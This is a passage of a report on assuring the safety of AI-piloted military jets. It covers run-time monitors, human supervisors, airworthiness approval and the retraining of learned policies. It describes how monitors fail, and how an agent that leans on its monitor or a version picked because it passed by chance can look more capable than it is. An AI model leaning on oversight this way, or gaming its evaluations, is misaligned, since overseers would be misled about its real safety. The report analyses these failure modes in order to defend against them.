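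The designers of the collision avoidance system ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues say this order proved critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off, leaving them without protection.

To decide what counted as a nuisance, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers concluded from the results that a recovery was not a nuisance if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

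This rule limits how much extra height the system can use to cover errors in its data. In the example dive, the jet loses about 190 metres in 1.5 seconds, so the system could start a 5 g recovery no higher than about 530 metres. A jet that could pull only 3 g would need 550 metres, so it would still crash. An uncrewed jet could use a larger margin because it has no human pilot who might get annoyed and switch the system off, but it would then be unable to fly some low-level missions.

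### Limits on the X-62A

The X-62A's safety trips date from the late 1990s, long before the jet carried AI agents. When the jet approaches a limit, a trip disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. This works much like a Simplex switch, but a person completes the recovery. Bill Gray, one of the safety pilots, told The Air Current that this can be "disconcerting", because the situation seems to keep getting worse before it slowly improves. An uncrewed jet needs a recovery that can continue without a pilot.

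Few of the X-62A's limits are public:

| Protection | Published limits | What happens at a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Safety trips | More than 200 limits | AI disengages and the safety pilot takes over |
| Dogfight rules | At least 10,000 feet high and 1,000 feet from other aircraft | Fight stops |
| Guardrails, height | Between 18,700 and 22,700 feet | Software gradually blends in a safe manoeuvre |
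| Guardrails, load | Between 0.2 and 4 g | Software clips the command |

Guardrails is experimental software that flew on the X-62A in September 2024. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, call it the first use of control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. At each moment it calculates

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

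When the jet is well inside the limits, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has control. λ rises to 1 as the predicted safety margin shrinks to zero. The backup is a level 180-degree turn, which moves the jet away from a boundary.

In 14 tests over five flights, a human pilot tried to break the limits. The jet stayed within its height limits and on the right side of a virtual boundary, even when the pilot spent about 25 seconds trying to roll towards it. But it exceeded its g limits by fractions of a g, because the model of how the jet responds to commands was too simple. Near the minimum height, the jet bobbed as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. In some tests it also lost speed rapidly, which Guardrails was not built to prevent.

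Singletary and colleagues present Guardrails as suitable for AI pilots too, but only a human flew these tests. A person trying to break the limits tests the software hard, but a neural network might misbehave in ways a person could not, such as reversing its commands many times a second. For the hypothetical Have Leash flight, Hobbs and colleagues planned to test the monitor with both a neural network and a scripted controller whose bad commands testers could choose. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) reports simulations in which a learned controller flew a model of the X-62A under a barrier-function filter.

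No published flight test of a military jet appears to compare the same learned agent with and without a monitor. *Learning When to Act* (2026) compares agents with and without one on much simpler systems, namely a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart and a small four-rotor drone. The agents learned both what to command and how long to wait before the next command. Without the monitor and the penalty for triggering it, they had to send commands 1.3 to 1.8 times as often. One measure of how far the system strayed from its target doubled for the cart and tripled for the drone. These results suggest that a monitor can improve an agent's performance, but they provide little evidence about rare accidents in a jet.

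### Whether a monitor makes the AI harmless

Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) makes a strong claim for run-time assurance. It accepts that a learned component may still contain surprises, but says the architecture ensures "no impact on system safety". Hobbs and colleagues more cautiously say that run-time assurance should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

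The cautious view is better supported, because the risk depends on how often the agent needs the monitor to intervene. If a retrained agent needs intervention ten times as often and the monitor misses the same share of cases, the jet will crash ten times as often, even though the monitor's verification is still valid.

If the monitor and the agent share sensors, both can fail at once. If both get their height from the same false GPS signal, the agent may fly too low while the monitor calculates that there is plenty of room. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025) reports successful flight tests of a collision-avoidance system that relies on cameras alone. Its barrier function uses the cameras' detections, so it cannot avoid an aircraft they miss. The test aircraft approached each other at up to 144 kilometres an hour. At the 1,200 miles an hour (about 1,930 kilometres an hour) reported for the X-62A's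 dogfights, the cameras would have to detect the other aircraft about 13 times as far away to give the same warning time.

Bad sensor data can also make a monitor dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues describe how a navigation failure could make Auto GCAS roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore has separate integrity checks that should stop it from acting on faulty data. An uncrewed jet could add a height sensor that the agent does not use, although the landing example showed that separate devices, such as a radar and a network, can share an error.

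Other hazards have no simple boundary. A monitor can calculate the distance to the ground, but no comparable quantity measures how close the AI is to mistaking a friendly aircraft for an enemy one. If the monitor relies on the same identification software as the AI, it will repeat the mistake. Designers can bar the jet from firing outside a set area or without permission, which reduces the harm from misidentification but doesn't make the identification more accurate. Poor tactics have no simple boundary either. An AI pilot could keep a safe height and distance throughout a mission and still lead a crewed fighter within range of enemy missiles.

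Adding more monitors can create conflicts between them. If another aircraft approaches a low-flying jet from slightly above, the air-collision monitor may command a descent just as the ground-collision monitor commands a climb. One NASA design, the Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture, deals with the most critical danger first, as a human pilot would. For example, it might climb to avoid the ground even if that means crossing a virtual boundary. An integrated system can look for a manoeuvre that avoids all the dangers at once, but it takes longer and costs more to develop. Guardrails combined its height limits and virtual boundary fairly easily because one level turn could satisfy both, but a jet caught between the ground and another aircraft may have no such manoeuvre.

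An agent may also come to rely on the monitor. If the monitor always intervenes in time and interventions do not reduce the agent's reward, the agent has no incentive to learn to stay away from the limit. In one version of the pendulum experiment in *Learning When to Act*, the agent could not choose how long to wait between commands, and the monitor overrode it on 80.6 per cent of steps. A conventional controller was in effect doing most of the balancing, so a test that checked only whether the pendulum stayed up might have overstated the agent's ability.

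Developers can discourage this by penalising interventions during training, counting them in every test and running the agent without the monitor in simulation. An increase in interventions after retraining would be a warning even if the jet had stayed within its limits.

Reliance on the monitor becomes a bigger problem if commanders relax the limits in combat. A jet may need to fly lower, turn harder or come closer to other aircraft than it did in tests. Auto GCAS lets pilots choose a mode for low flying that has smaller safety buffers but gives less protection. Aerospace Testing International reported that the X-62A's HAVE HOLIDAYS project tested rules that keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by the user. Such a limit may be quick to change, but the existing test results come from flights under the old one. For example, if tests stopped whenever an agent went below 10,000 feet, they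 don't show that it can fly safely at 1,000 feet.

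## The human operator as a safeguard

When automatic limits fail to catch a danger, the last protection is usually a person who can take over. That person has to notice the fault, work out what is happening and choose the right response in time. Their chances of doing so depend on where they sit and how many aircraft they are watching.

### Three kinds of supervision

A safety pilot sits in the aircraft and can take over from the agent, as on the VENOM F-16s. The pilot has to notice that the agent is flying the aircraft into danger, but can see outside and feel the aircraft move. If the radio link fails, the pilot can still take over but may not receive warnings from the test team on the ground.

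A remote operator watches one aircraft from a ground station and has to spot a fault from numbers, pictures and messages. If the link fails, the aircraft can only follow instructions set in advance. The British Army's Watchkeeper surveillance drone, for example, eventually flies to an emergency recovery site if contact doesn't return, according to the Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016).

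A fighter pilot directing several uncrewed jets also has to fly their own aircraft and fight. These collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) respond to what Aerospace America calls "intent-based commands", in which the pilot gives a goal and the jet chooses how to reach it. This reduces the pilot's workload but makes faults harder to notice, because an unexpected turn may be a mistake or a sensible way to reach the goal. If the link fails, the jet needs a plan that the pilot can predict, since a jet that suddenly turned for home could cross the formation.

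In the example dive used for automatic recoveries, the jet loses 125 metres of altitude for each second of delay, and a 5 g pull-up takes another 213 metres. Suppose a safety pilot needs 3 seconds to notice the dive and start the pull-up, and a remote operator needs 6. A fighter pilot also needs 6 seconds after looking at the diving jet, but spends 12 seconds on their own aircraft and then 3 on each uncrewed jet in turn. With two uncrewed jets, a dive that starts just after the pilot looks away from that jet goes unseen for 15 seconds.

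| Who or what reacts | Delay before the pull-up | Height needed |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic system | 1 second | 340 metres |
| Safety pilot | 3 seconds | 590 metres |
| Remote operator of one jet | 6 seconds | 960 metres |
| Fighter pilot with two jets | Up to 21 seconds | 2,840 metres |
| Fighter pilot with four jets | Up to 27 seconds | 3,590 metres |

These reaction times are invented, and real ones would vary with training, fatigue and the displays. An alarm would shorten the fighter pilot's delay, but software that can detect the dive could also start the pull-up itself. The human is most needed for faults that the software cannot detect, which trigger no alarm.

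### What Boeing assumed about pilots

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX was conventional automation that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. In the original design, a high reading from one sensor was enough to trigger it. If the pilots trimmed the nose back up and the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed it down again five seconds later.

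Boeing rated unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". In its rating, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, act immediately and follow a procedure they had memorised.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, criticised how Boeing had tested this assumption. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing moved the simulated aircraft's tail stabiliser as MCAS would and watched how pilots responded. It did not simulate a faulty sensor, so the pilots did not get the other warnings that such a fault would set off. In service, these included a control column that shook to warn of a stall and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed.

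Three crews faced this combination:

- On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the crew switched off the electric trim, which stopped MCAS from moving the stabiliser. They switched it back on, saw the problem return, switched it off again and finished the flight trimming by hand.
- On the same aircraft's next flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered it each time, but not fully in the last few cases. All 189 people on board died.
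- On an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the crew appear to have switched off the trim while the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down. Flight data suggest that the trim was later on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. All 157 people on board died.

The NTSB found that none of the three crews responded as Boeing assumed. One crew still saved its aircraft, but Boeing's rating depended on pilots catching the fault almost every time.

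Boeing held that the pilots should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and follow a longstanding procedure (Koenig and Krisher, *Safety board*). The NTSB said its report did not analyse the pilots' actions, so the report does not settle how much they could have done. The NTSB's criticism holds either way, because Boeing had not tested its assumption about how pilots would respond with the alerts that a real failure would produce. Boeing was also following FAA guidance that allowed manufacturers to assume pilots would act immediately. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to develop better methods for testing how pilots respond and to require other manufacturers to check their assessments.

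A military programme could wrongly assume that an operator will respond to a fault in time. MIL-STD-882E requires less analysis of some software if independent safeguards have time to act. Before a team counts a watching operator as one of those safeguards, it should measure how often operators act in time, using the real displays and every alarm that would accompany the fault.

### How a drone "landed" at 325 feet

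Watchkeeper's operators send commands, and the drone's computer moves the controls. Its landing software is conventional too. The designers left out a switch on the main wheels, partly because rough landing strips might damage it, so the software had to infer a touchdown from other measurements. A normal landing went like this:

1. At 7 metres, the drone began to level off.
2. When its laser altimeters read less than 1 metre, the software opened a short window in which it could register a touchdown.
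3. It registered one if a − q was greater than 7, where a was a measure of vertical acceleration in metres per second squared and q was the rate at which the nose was rising, in degrees per second.
4. After checking for a bounce, it set the drone's status to "on ground" and pushed the nose down to give the front wheel grip.

At touchdown, the jolt makes *a* positive and the falling nose makes *q* negative, so the difference *a* − *q* is large. A sharp nose-down movement in the air can also make it large. If *a* were −4 and *q* were −12, for example, the difference would be 8.

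On 2 November 2015, an Army crew was bringing the drone WK006 back to Boscombe Down in southern England through low cloud. Following the procedure for that weather, they selected an override called "altitude deviation". A known fault had swapped the names of two overrides, so this one disabled the automatic abort that triggers when the drone is too close to the ground.

When the drone was about 110 metres up, its laser altimeters picked up reflections from the cloud and read less than a metre, so the software opened the touchdown window. When the drone had not begun rolling along a runway within 2.8 seconds, the software aborted the landing and displayed "LAND STATUS TIMEOUT". The same thing happened on the next attempt, when the software also registered a false touchdown.

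The crew discussed the problem with the officer who had authorised the flight. He did not put on a headset, and the Defence Safety Authority (2016) found that this prevented him from fully assessing their plan. The crew then selected "master override", which cancels every automatic abort, to make sure the drone would land.

On the third approach, the drone pitched down to reach its glide path and the software again registered a touchdown. At 325 feet, the software set the status to "on ground", and the status stayed that way. The drone flew a normal approach for another 57 seconds. At 7 metres, the software went straight to the step that pushes the nose down, and the drone hit the runway 1.5 seconds later at an angle of 35 degrees. Nobody was hurt, but the drone was beyond economical repair.

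| Protection | What happened on the last approach |
|---|---|
| Abort if too close to the ground | Disabled by both overrides |
| Abort if no landing roll follows within 2.8 seconds | Disabled by master override |
| Abort if height readings disagree | Disabled by master override, although the lasers read under 2 metres at a height of 136 feet |
| Manual abort by the crew | Available but not used |

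At 136 feet, the software did reject the laser readings, but it kept the "on ground" status that they had helped to produce.

A manual abort would have reset the status to "in air", and the crew had almost a minute to order one. But to know it was needed, they had to understand that a brief "air jump" message meant the software had registered a touchdown and a bounce while the aircraft was more than 300 feet up. They also saw the timeout message again, but they had chosen the override to get past the timeout abort. Once the nose dropped, a remote operator had only 1.5 seconds, which was too short to do anything useful.

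The manual abort also depended on the radio link. Normally, the software aborts a landing if it loses contact with the ground station. Master override cancels that abort as well, so if the link had failed during the approach, neither the operator nor the software could have aborted the landing.

Overrides have a legitimate purpose, because a drone that keeps aborting landings will eventually run out of fuel. But WK006 had taken off with fuel for about 14 hours and had flown for less than five. Darkness was approaching, and the captain reported feeling pressure to land within the crew's permitted working hours, although several hours remained. The cockpit recording contains no discussion of waiting for a gap in the cloud.

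The Defence Safety Authority named three causes: the cloud, the use of laser readings at that height and flawed software logic. It recommended changing the software so that it could not register a landing while the aircraft was still in the air.

The Army had already had a warning from the crash of another Watchkeeper, WK031, at West Wales Airport on 16 October 2014. Its software had registered a false touchdown in turbulence. That crew had also selected master override, partly because they feared that a wet runway would make the laser altimeters give faulty readings, according to FlightGlobal's *Crashed Watchkeeper thought it had landed*. If the laser readings are faulty, master override opens the touchdown window at 20 metres instead of 1 metre, and WK031 was lost because this gave turbulence more time to produce a false touchdown.

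### Stepping in at the wrong moment

The loss of WK050 on 13 June 2018 was almost the reverse. The drone landed beyond its planned touchdown point at West Wales Airport, and its computer did not detect that it was on the ground. Near the end of the runway, the software aborted the landing and the drone climbed away. The pilot cut the engine when the drone was 12 metres up, and it glided over a road and hit a tree near a school (Forces News, *Military Drone Crashed Into A Tree In Wales, MOD Report Reveals*, 2019).

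Forces News quotes the official report as saying that the drone "would have completed its automatic go-around", evidently if the pilot had not intervened. The crew could then have tried another landing. This is easier to recognise in hindsight than it was from the ground station while the drone was unexpectedly taking off again.

A simple rule such as "intervene when in doubt" would have helped with WK006 but caused the loss of WK050. To decide correctly whether to intervene, the crews needed to know what the software had registered and what it would do next. Janes reported that after two more Watchkeeper crashes in 2017, Lieutenant General Richard Felton, a former head of the Defence Safety Authority, criticised Thales and the Ministry of Defence for giving operators "a disproportionate level of complexity".

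Operators sometimes save aircraft. On 29 December 2020, both engines of a civil drone stopped while it was circling before landing at Lydd in south-east England. A pilot on the ground who could see the drone took control and landed it undamaged, according to *Tekever AR5 Evolution Mk 2, G-TEKV* (2021). Conditions favoured a takeover because the failure was obvious, the drone was already beside the runway, and the pilot could fly it directly. A fighter pilot directing jets beyond visual range would have none of these advantages if a jet's mission autonomy made a subtle mistake.

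### Helping the supervisor

Better displays could make that kind of mistake easier to spot. The XQ-58A test team recommended showing operators the autonomy's planned actions. Such a display could also have helped the WK006 crew, if it had shown that the drone's status was "on ground" and that it would lower its nose next. But the display would show only what the software reports, and a learned policy that chooses each action a fraction of a second ahead may have no longer-term plan to show.

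Another approach is to help pilots diagnose faults. Stanford University and the US Air Force Test Pilot School have tested a cockpit assistant that runs on an iPad and searches manuals and emergency procedures. FlightGlobal reports that 24 student test pilots flew a Learjet 25 through scenarios with and without the assistant, so that researchers could measure its effect on workload, decisions and the diagnosis of ambiguous failures. The researchers tried rarer and more dangerous combinations of failures in a simulator.

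In January 2026, the researchers were still analysing the results, which they planned to publish in an academic paper. The design is useful because it directly compares flying with and without the assistant, but the study is too small to rule out rare harm. Even if the assistant misled none of the 24 pilots, it could still mislead up to 12 per cent of pilots in general. Student test pilots may also be better than most pilots at noticing bad advice.

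The assistant could address part of the problem the NTSB described, that several simultaneous alerts made it hard to see what to do first. It would help less if the pilot has not noticed that anything is wrong.

### Permission to shoot

In the XQ-58A tests, agents had to ask permission before taking a simulated shot. Approving a shot is easier for a human than general monitoring, because the software prompts the pilot when a decision is needed. The pilot still needs time and independent information to make a good decision. Two aircraft closing at 600 metres a second get 6 kilometres closer in the 10 seconds a pilot might take to check a target. A pilot who sees only the agent's identification of the target can do little more than trust it. If the link fails, a jet that needs permission must hold its fire, which protects people from a mistaken shot but may leave the formation exposed.

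The American policy behind such arrangements is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which dates from 2012. The 2023 edition requires weapon systems to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation, and the directive does not require a person to approve every shot. It permits weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, though these generally need approval from senior officials.

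Officials often describe the rule more strictly. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Borger of the Air Force's Air Combat Command cited the directive when an audience asked about lethal autonomous systems. Aerospace America summarises it as requiring humans "to remain in control of lethal decisions", with operators confirming that a target is hostile and authorising the weapon's release. This may accurately describe how the Air Force intends to use CCAs, but it goes further than the directive. A commander who sends a weapon to attack any radar of a certain type within a set area for one hour might satisfy the directive without approving any particular target, whereas the stricter description would require someone to approve each attack.

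Neither version is much evidence of whether the aircraft flies safely. A jet could fire only with human permission and still collide with the fighter beside it. The autopilot error that brought down the YFQ-42A would have been just as dangerous with a person in full control of the aircraft's weapons. But the directive also calls for rigorous testing of a weapon system's hardware and software, and the results could support a claim about flight safety under the conditions tested.

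## Approval to fly and changes after fielding

Most armed forces decide for themselves whether the evidence for one of their aircraft is good enough to let it fly, while a civil regulator makes that decision for airliners. Department of Defense policy requires an airworthiness assessment for every aircraft that the US military owns, leases or operates, and each service carries out the assessments under its own rules. Ukraine's defence ministry regulates military flying through its own aviation authority, according to a presentation published by the European Defence Agency (2025).

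The technical criteria are more international. The European Defence Agency's *European Military Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2018) follow an American handbook, MIL-HDBK-516C.

The weakness of this arrangement is that the same organisation wants the aircraft, pays for it and judges whether it is airworthy. The US Air Force tries to separate these roles. The Department of the Air Force's *Airworthiness* (2025) requires an airworthiness office that is "sufficiently independent of acquisition program and operational influence" to make objective assessments.

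### How the US Air Force approves an aircraft

Approval to fly starts with the criteria in MIL-HDBK-516C, the Department of Defense's *Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2014), which cover structures, propulsion, system safety, software and other subjects. An aircraft's chief engineer selects the criteria that apply and states how the programme will show that the design meets each one. A senior engineer outside the programme, the Technical Airworthiness Authority, then approves the selection.

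Under the Department of the Air Force's *Airworthiness* (2024), an instruction that the service replaced with a new edition in June 2025, the chief engineer collects the evidence and reports which criteria the design meets. Each unmet criterion may indicate a hazard. The programme must remove the hazard, or an official must accept the risk, before the authority approves the aircraft.

The US Air Force's *Airworthiness Approvals* (2022) describes two kinds of approval that the authority can issue. A Military Type Certificate is for a design that substantially meets its criteria, normally with only Low and Medium risks remaining. A Military Flight Release is for a design that doesn't yet do so. It restricts how the aircraft may fly and expires on a set date or after an event such as the end of a test programme. Test aircraft fly under these releases, but the authority can also issue them for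 operations. For an uncrewed aircraft, either approval also covers the ground control station.

The higher the risk, the more senior the official who must accept it. Under long-standing Pentagon acquisition policy, a programme manager can accept Low and Medium risks, an executive in charge of several programmes accepts Serious risks, and the service's acquisition chief accepts High risks. The US Air Force's *Airworthiness Risk Assessment and Acceptance* (2020) lists whom the programme must consult before a risk is accepted. For a Serious risk, they include the Air Force Safety Center and staff from the command that will fly the aircraft. For a High risk, the programme must also consult that command's commander and the Air Force's chief of safety.

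Programmes used to seek these acceptances several times during testing. In April 2024 the Air Force introduced a single acceptance of design risks before the first flight, after which test commanders manage the risks of testing. For the largest programmes, the acquisition chief reviews High risks at least once a year and must be told of new ones immediately. The single acceptance saves time, but an official can accept only risks already identified. A programme that keeps retraining its software during testing may add risks that nobody knew about when the official signed.

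### Guidance on learned software

*Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022) appears to be the US Air Force's only public airworthiness notice specifically about learned software. According to the notice, neural networks and similar designs typically do not meet all of the handbook's expectations for verifying software. A programme that uses them in a safety-critical function may therefore need a special architecture and its own tailored criteria, and should consult the airworthiness office early. The notice is advisory and contains no criteria. The consultancy Dayton Aerospace lists it as current in its online *USAF Airworthiness Certification Library*.

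The notice describes such software as "non-deterministic", which is misleading for fixed networks such as the one that estimates the landing jet's height. Their output is hard to predict for untested inputs, but it is not random. A team that thought it was random might repeat one test a thousand times instead of testing a thousand different situations.

The Pentagon published a new edition of its airworthiness certification handbook, MIL-HDBK-516D, on 29 May 2026. Dayton Aerospace's announcement, *USAF Publishes MIL-HDBK-516D, Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2026), explains that the new edition separates the checks a programme needs before flight testing from those it needs before operations. The announcement mentions no criteria specific to AI. The split could still help programmes with learned components by clarifying which evidence they need before flight testing and which they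 can gather during it.

### The British system

Britain set up its Military Aviation Authority (MAA) in 2010, after the Nimrod Review. Under MAA rules, named senior officers called duty holders are personally accountable for the risk to life from the aircraft they operate. They must make that risk tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, which means reducing it further unless the cost would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. A British duty holder must therefore ask whether a reasonable further improvement is available, even for a risk that an American official could accept because a table rates it Medium.

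The Military Aviation Authority (MAA) has published two notices that offer the military aviation community guidance on AI. *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Safety Critical Systems* (2024) covered systems with a "direct influence" on the flight path. The MAA had withdrawn it by October 2025, when it issued *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025), which covers safety-related systems with "an influence" on the flight path. Software that suggests a route to a remote pilot might fall under only the newer wording.

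A separate directive, JSP 936, applies to AI throughout British defence, and its first part is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, a summary in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the directive's principles as human centricity, responsibility, understanding, reliability, and the mitigation of bias and harm. The directive also sets requirements for safety, security and assurance throughout a system's life. According to the training material *Principles into Practice*, staff who work with AI must be suitably qualified and experienced, so that they understand a system's behaviour and limits.

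For an aircraft, this requirement supports the duty holder system, because an officer cannot sensibly accept the risk from a learned policy without advisers who can judge the test evidence. Turning general principles into checks on a particular system is harder, and *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines the practical difficulties.

### How safe is safe enough without a crew

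The US Air Force bulletin on risk contains no target loss rate for uncrewed aircraft, and programmes are not supposed to derive design requirements from it. But it does set the rates at which a hazard counts as a Low, Medium, Serious or High risk. Unlike the general descriptions in MIL-STD-882E, such as "several times" in the life of a fleet, these are rates per flight hour or sortie. A programme that wants a type certificate will normally need every hazard to be Medium or lower, so the thresholds act much like targets:

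| Worst result of the hazard | Rate needed for a Medium risk | Loss-free hours needed to show it | Time for 150 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, or a loss of $10 million or more | Below 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 100 years |
| Loss of $1 million to $10 million | Below 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 10 years |
| Loss of $100,000 to $1 million | Below 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 1 year |

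The last two columns apply the rule of three to the hypothetical fleet that flies 30,000 hours a year. A programme cannot show from flight hours alone that a $25 million jet meets the strictest threshold, so it has to rely mostly on analysis and independent safeguards. The thresholds apply to each hazard separately. A jet with ten catastrophic hazards, each occurring slightly less than once in a million hours, could crash about once in 100,000 hours.

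Small drones can follow a simpler approval process. Under US Air Force rules, the drone must cost less than $1 million to replace, among other conditions. If the military need is compelling, the Air Force Test Center's *Airworthiness* (2025) allows engineers to assess an eligible drone from its flight history, manuals and safety procedures, without certifying its design.

The danger to people on the ground depends on the route as well as the software. When few people live below, the chance per hour of a crash that hits someone is roughly

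loss rate × crash area × population density

Suppose a jet crashes once in 10,000 flight hours and its wreckage covers 2,000 square metres, or 0.002 square kilometres. Over a desert range with one person per 10 square kilometres, that area contains 0.0002 people on average, so a crash would hit someone about once in 50 million hours. Over a town with 2,000 people per square kilometre, it contains four people on average, so nearly every crash would hit someone unless buildings protected them. If such a hit could kill, the same jet with the same software poses a Medium risk to people on the ground over the range and a High risk over the town.

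An approval can therefore restrict a jet to the range. The navigation system and the virtual boundary then matter more to safety, because a jet with a high crash rate could leave the range by mistake and crash outside it.

Shared airspace is harder to control. Civil pilots have a duty to look out for other aircraft, but an uncrewed jet has nobody on board to do so. The FAA manages access to American civil airspace, and a military airworthiness approval does not by itself let an uncrewed jet fly among airliners. Crewed escorts or ground radar can help watch for other aircraft on a transit flight. When the jet flies in formation with a crewed fighter, however, the collision hazard always belongs in the strictest row of the table.

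### Accepting more risk to save time

Colonel Alec Spencer directs the Air Force's SEEK EAGLE Office, which decides which weapons an aircraft may carry and release. At a 2026 conference, speaking about weapons clearance rather than autonomy, he described moving his engineers away from a 99.9 per cent solution for every clearance. Aerospace America reports that he wants them to accept an 80 per cent solution when combat units have an urgent need. The engineers describe the remaining risk clearly, and Spencer accepts it for the Air Force, especially when delay could lead to deaths.

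The same reasoning could apply to uncrewed jets in a war. If the jets would save two pilots a month by taking over dangerous missions, six more months of testing would mean 12 more pilot deaths. If that testing would prevent only three deaths caused by the jets, waiting would do more harm than good. Air Force policy allows such decisions by letting commanders carry out missions when a timely airworthiness assessment or approval is not feasible, as long as they take prudent steps to reduce the risk.

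Both figures in this argument are guesses, and a service that wants the jets may overestimate how many pilots they will save. Learned software also makes the remaining risk hard to describe, and if engineers cannot describe it, the official who accepts it does so without knowing what it is. Spencer wants to rely more on analogy and detailed models, which makes sense for a new bomb that resembles one already in use, but engineers have no comparable way to judge whether two learned policies are similar enough for an analogy to hold.

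A software fault would also be in every jet running the same version. If an enemy discovered it, the air force might have to ground the whole fleet mid-war and lose the time it had saved. Fighter crews and people living near airfields would bear much of the risk without any say in accepting it.

The case for approving the jets quickly is strongest when a war has begun, few people live under the route and the approval expires soon. In peacetime, a delay leads to deaths only if a war starts before the jets are ready. That possibility justifies testing quickly, but it is a weaker reason to skip tests that would show where the jets can safely fly.

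### Why a retrained policy needs a new approval

The US Air Force defines airworthiness as a property of a configuration, meaning a particular combination of hardware and software used within set limits. Each aircraft that matches the approved configuration receives its own certificate. A change to the configuration, the intended use, the restrictions or the accepted risks requires a new approval, because the old evidence may no longer apply to the aircraft.

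Retraining a guidance model can be as important a change as rewriting the jet's control software, because the model's weights determine what the jet does. It could easily be mistaken for a routine data update, since developers may only load a new file of weights, often exactly the same size as the old one, without changing the wiring or ordinary code.

US Air Force guidance calls for a modification to be described in enough detail for an outside engineer to understand how it affects the airworthiness criteria. For ordinary software, developers can show which lines they changed. Retraining a model may change nearly every weight, so a list of the differences would be useless. Developers need to describe what they changed in the training data, the rewards and the simulator instead.

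Suppose pilots complain that an uncrewed jet turns away from other aircraft too early. The developers reduce the penalty for coming within a mile, add simulated encounters and retrain the manoeuvre policy. The new version needs the following checks:

| Evidence for the old version | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Sensor trials | Still valid if the sensors and flight conditions stay the same |
| Random simulated encounters | Run them all again and compare the versions for each type of encounter |
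| Search for failures | Repeat it, and look for cases where only the new version fails |
| Proofs about the network | Repeat them, because each proof covers one set of weights |
| Speed and outputs on the flight computer | Check them again |
| Verification of the separate monitor | Still valid if the aircraft and limits are unchanged, but count the interventions again |
| Flights compared with simulation | Keep those where both versions fly alike, and make new flights where they differ |

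The developers then run a million simulated encounters with each version and count how often the jet comes within 500 feet of another aircraft:

| Type of encounter | Number | Old version too close | New version too close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft flies straight | 900,000 | 90 | 30 |
| Other aircraft turns | 99,000 | 60 | 40 |
| Crewed fighter joins from below | 1,000 | 0 | 50 |
| All encounters | 1,000,000 | 150 | 120 |

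The new version is 20 per cent better overall, but it comes too close in one out of 20 joins from below, which the old version handled without a failure. If a fighter joins from below twice per mission, it will come too close about once every ten missions.

A short flight test could easily miss this. If testers flew 100 encounters in the same proportions as the simulation, they would have about a 10 per cent chance of including even one join from below. They need to choose flights that cover the situations where the two versions behave differently.

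### Agreeing on changes in advance

Repeating the full approval process for every retraining could take so long that a squadron keeps flying a version with a known fault. One solution is to agree on a change plan before the first version enters service. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts these plans for medical devices that use AI. No such plan for a military AI pilot appears to be public.

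For the patrol jet, the plan might allow developers to add training encounters and adjust certain rewards. Adding a sensor, giving the policy a new task or relaxing the monitor's limits would require a full assessment. The plan would list the tests for each new version and set a pass mark for every type of encounter, so that a good average could not hide a failure on one type. It would also require developers to keep the previous version ready to reload.

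A new version that is just as good as the old one can still miss a pass mark by chance. If there are 40 types of encounter and it has a 5 per cent chance of failing each test this way, it would fail two on average. The plan should therefore specify in advance how many more simulations the team will run after a failure. Otherwise, the team may be tempted to dismiss any bad result as chance.

Developers could also train 20 versions and submit the only one that passes, which might have passed by luck. An independent team can reduce this problem by keeping some test encounters secret and recording how many versions the developers have tried.

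The Air Force's rules could accommodate much of this. One approval can cover several configurations, but only if the assessment included them all, which excludes networks that have not been built yet. The authority could instead approve the procedure and let a delegated engineer issue a supplementary approval for each version that passes.

The Air Force Test Center has a similar arrangement for temporary modifications to test aircraft. Its engineers decide whether a modification affects airworthiness and whether the current flight release still covers it. Since September 2025, a chief engineer at the centre has been able to issue a new release if the modification meets every relevant section of the handbook. Otherwise, the draft release goes to the director of engineering. Learned software in a safety-critical function would often need to go to the director, because it typically does not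 meet some of the handbook's software expectations.

### Monitoring in service

When a programme asks to extend a flight release, the Air Force requires the fleet's flight hours and a list of its most serious accidents, with their causes and the corrective action. These records are useful but reveal problems slowly. At one loss per 100,000 flight hours, a fleet of 150 aircraft would lose an aircraft about every three years.

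Near misses reveal problems sooner than crashes do. Suppose the jet's collision monitor intervened once per 100 flight hours in tests. The fleet flies 2,500 hours a month, so it should record about 25 interventions. If it records 60 one month, something has almost certainly changed. The cause might be a new software version, a worn sensor or a different kind of mission.

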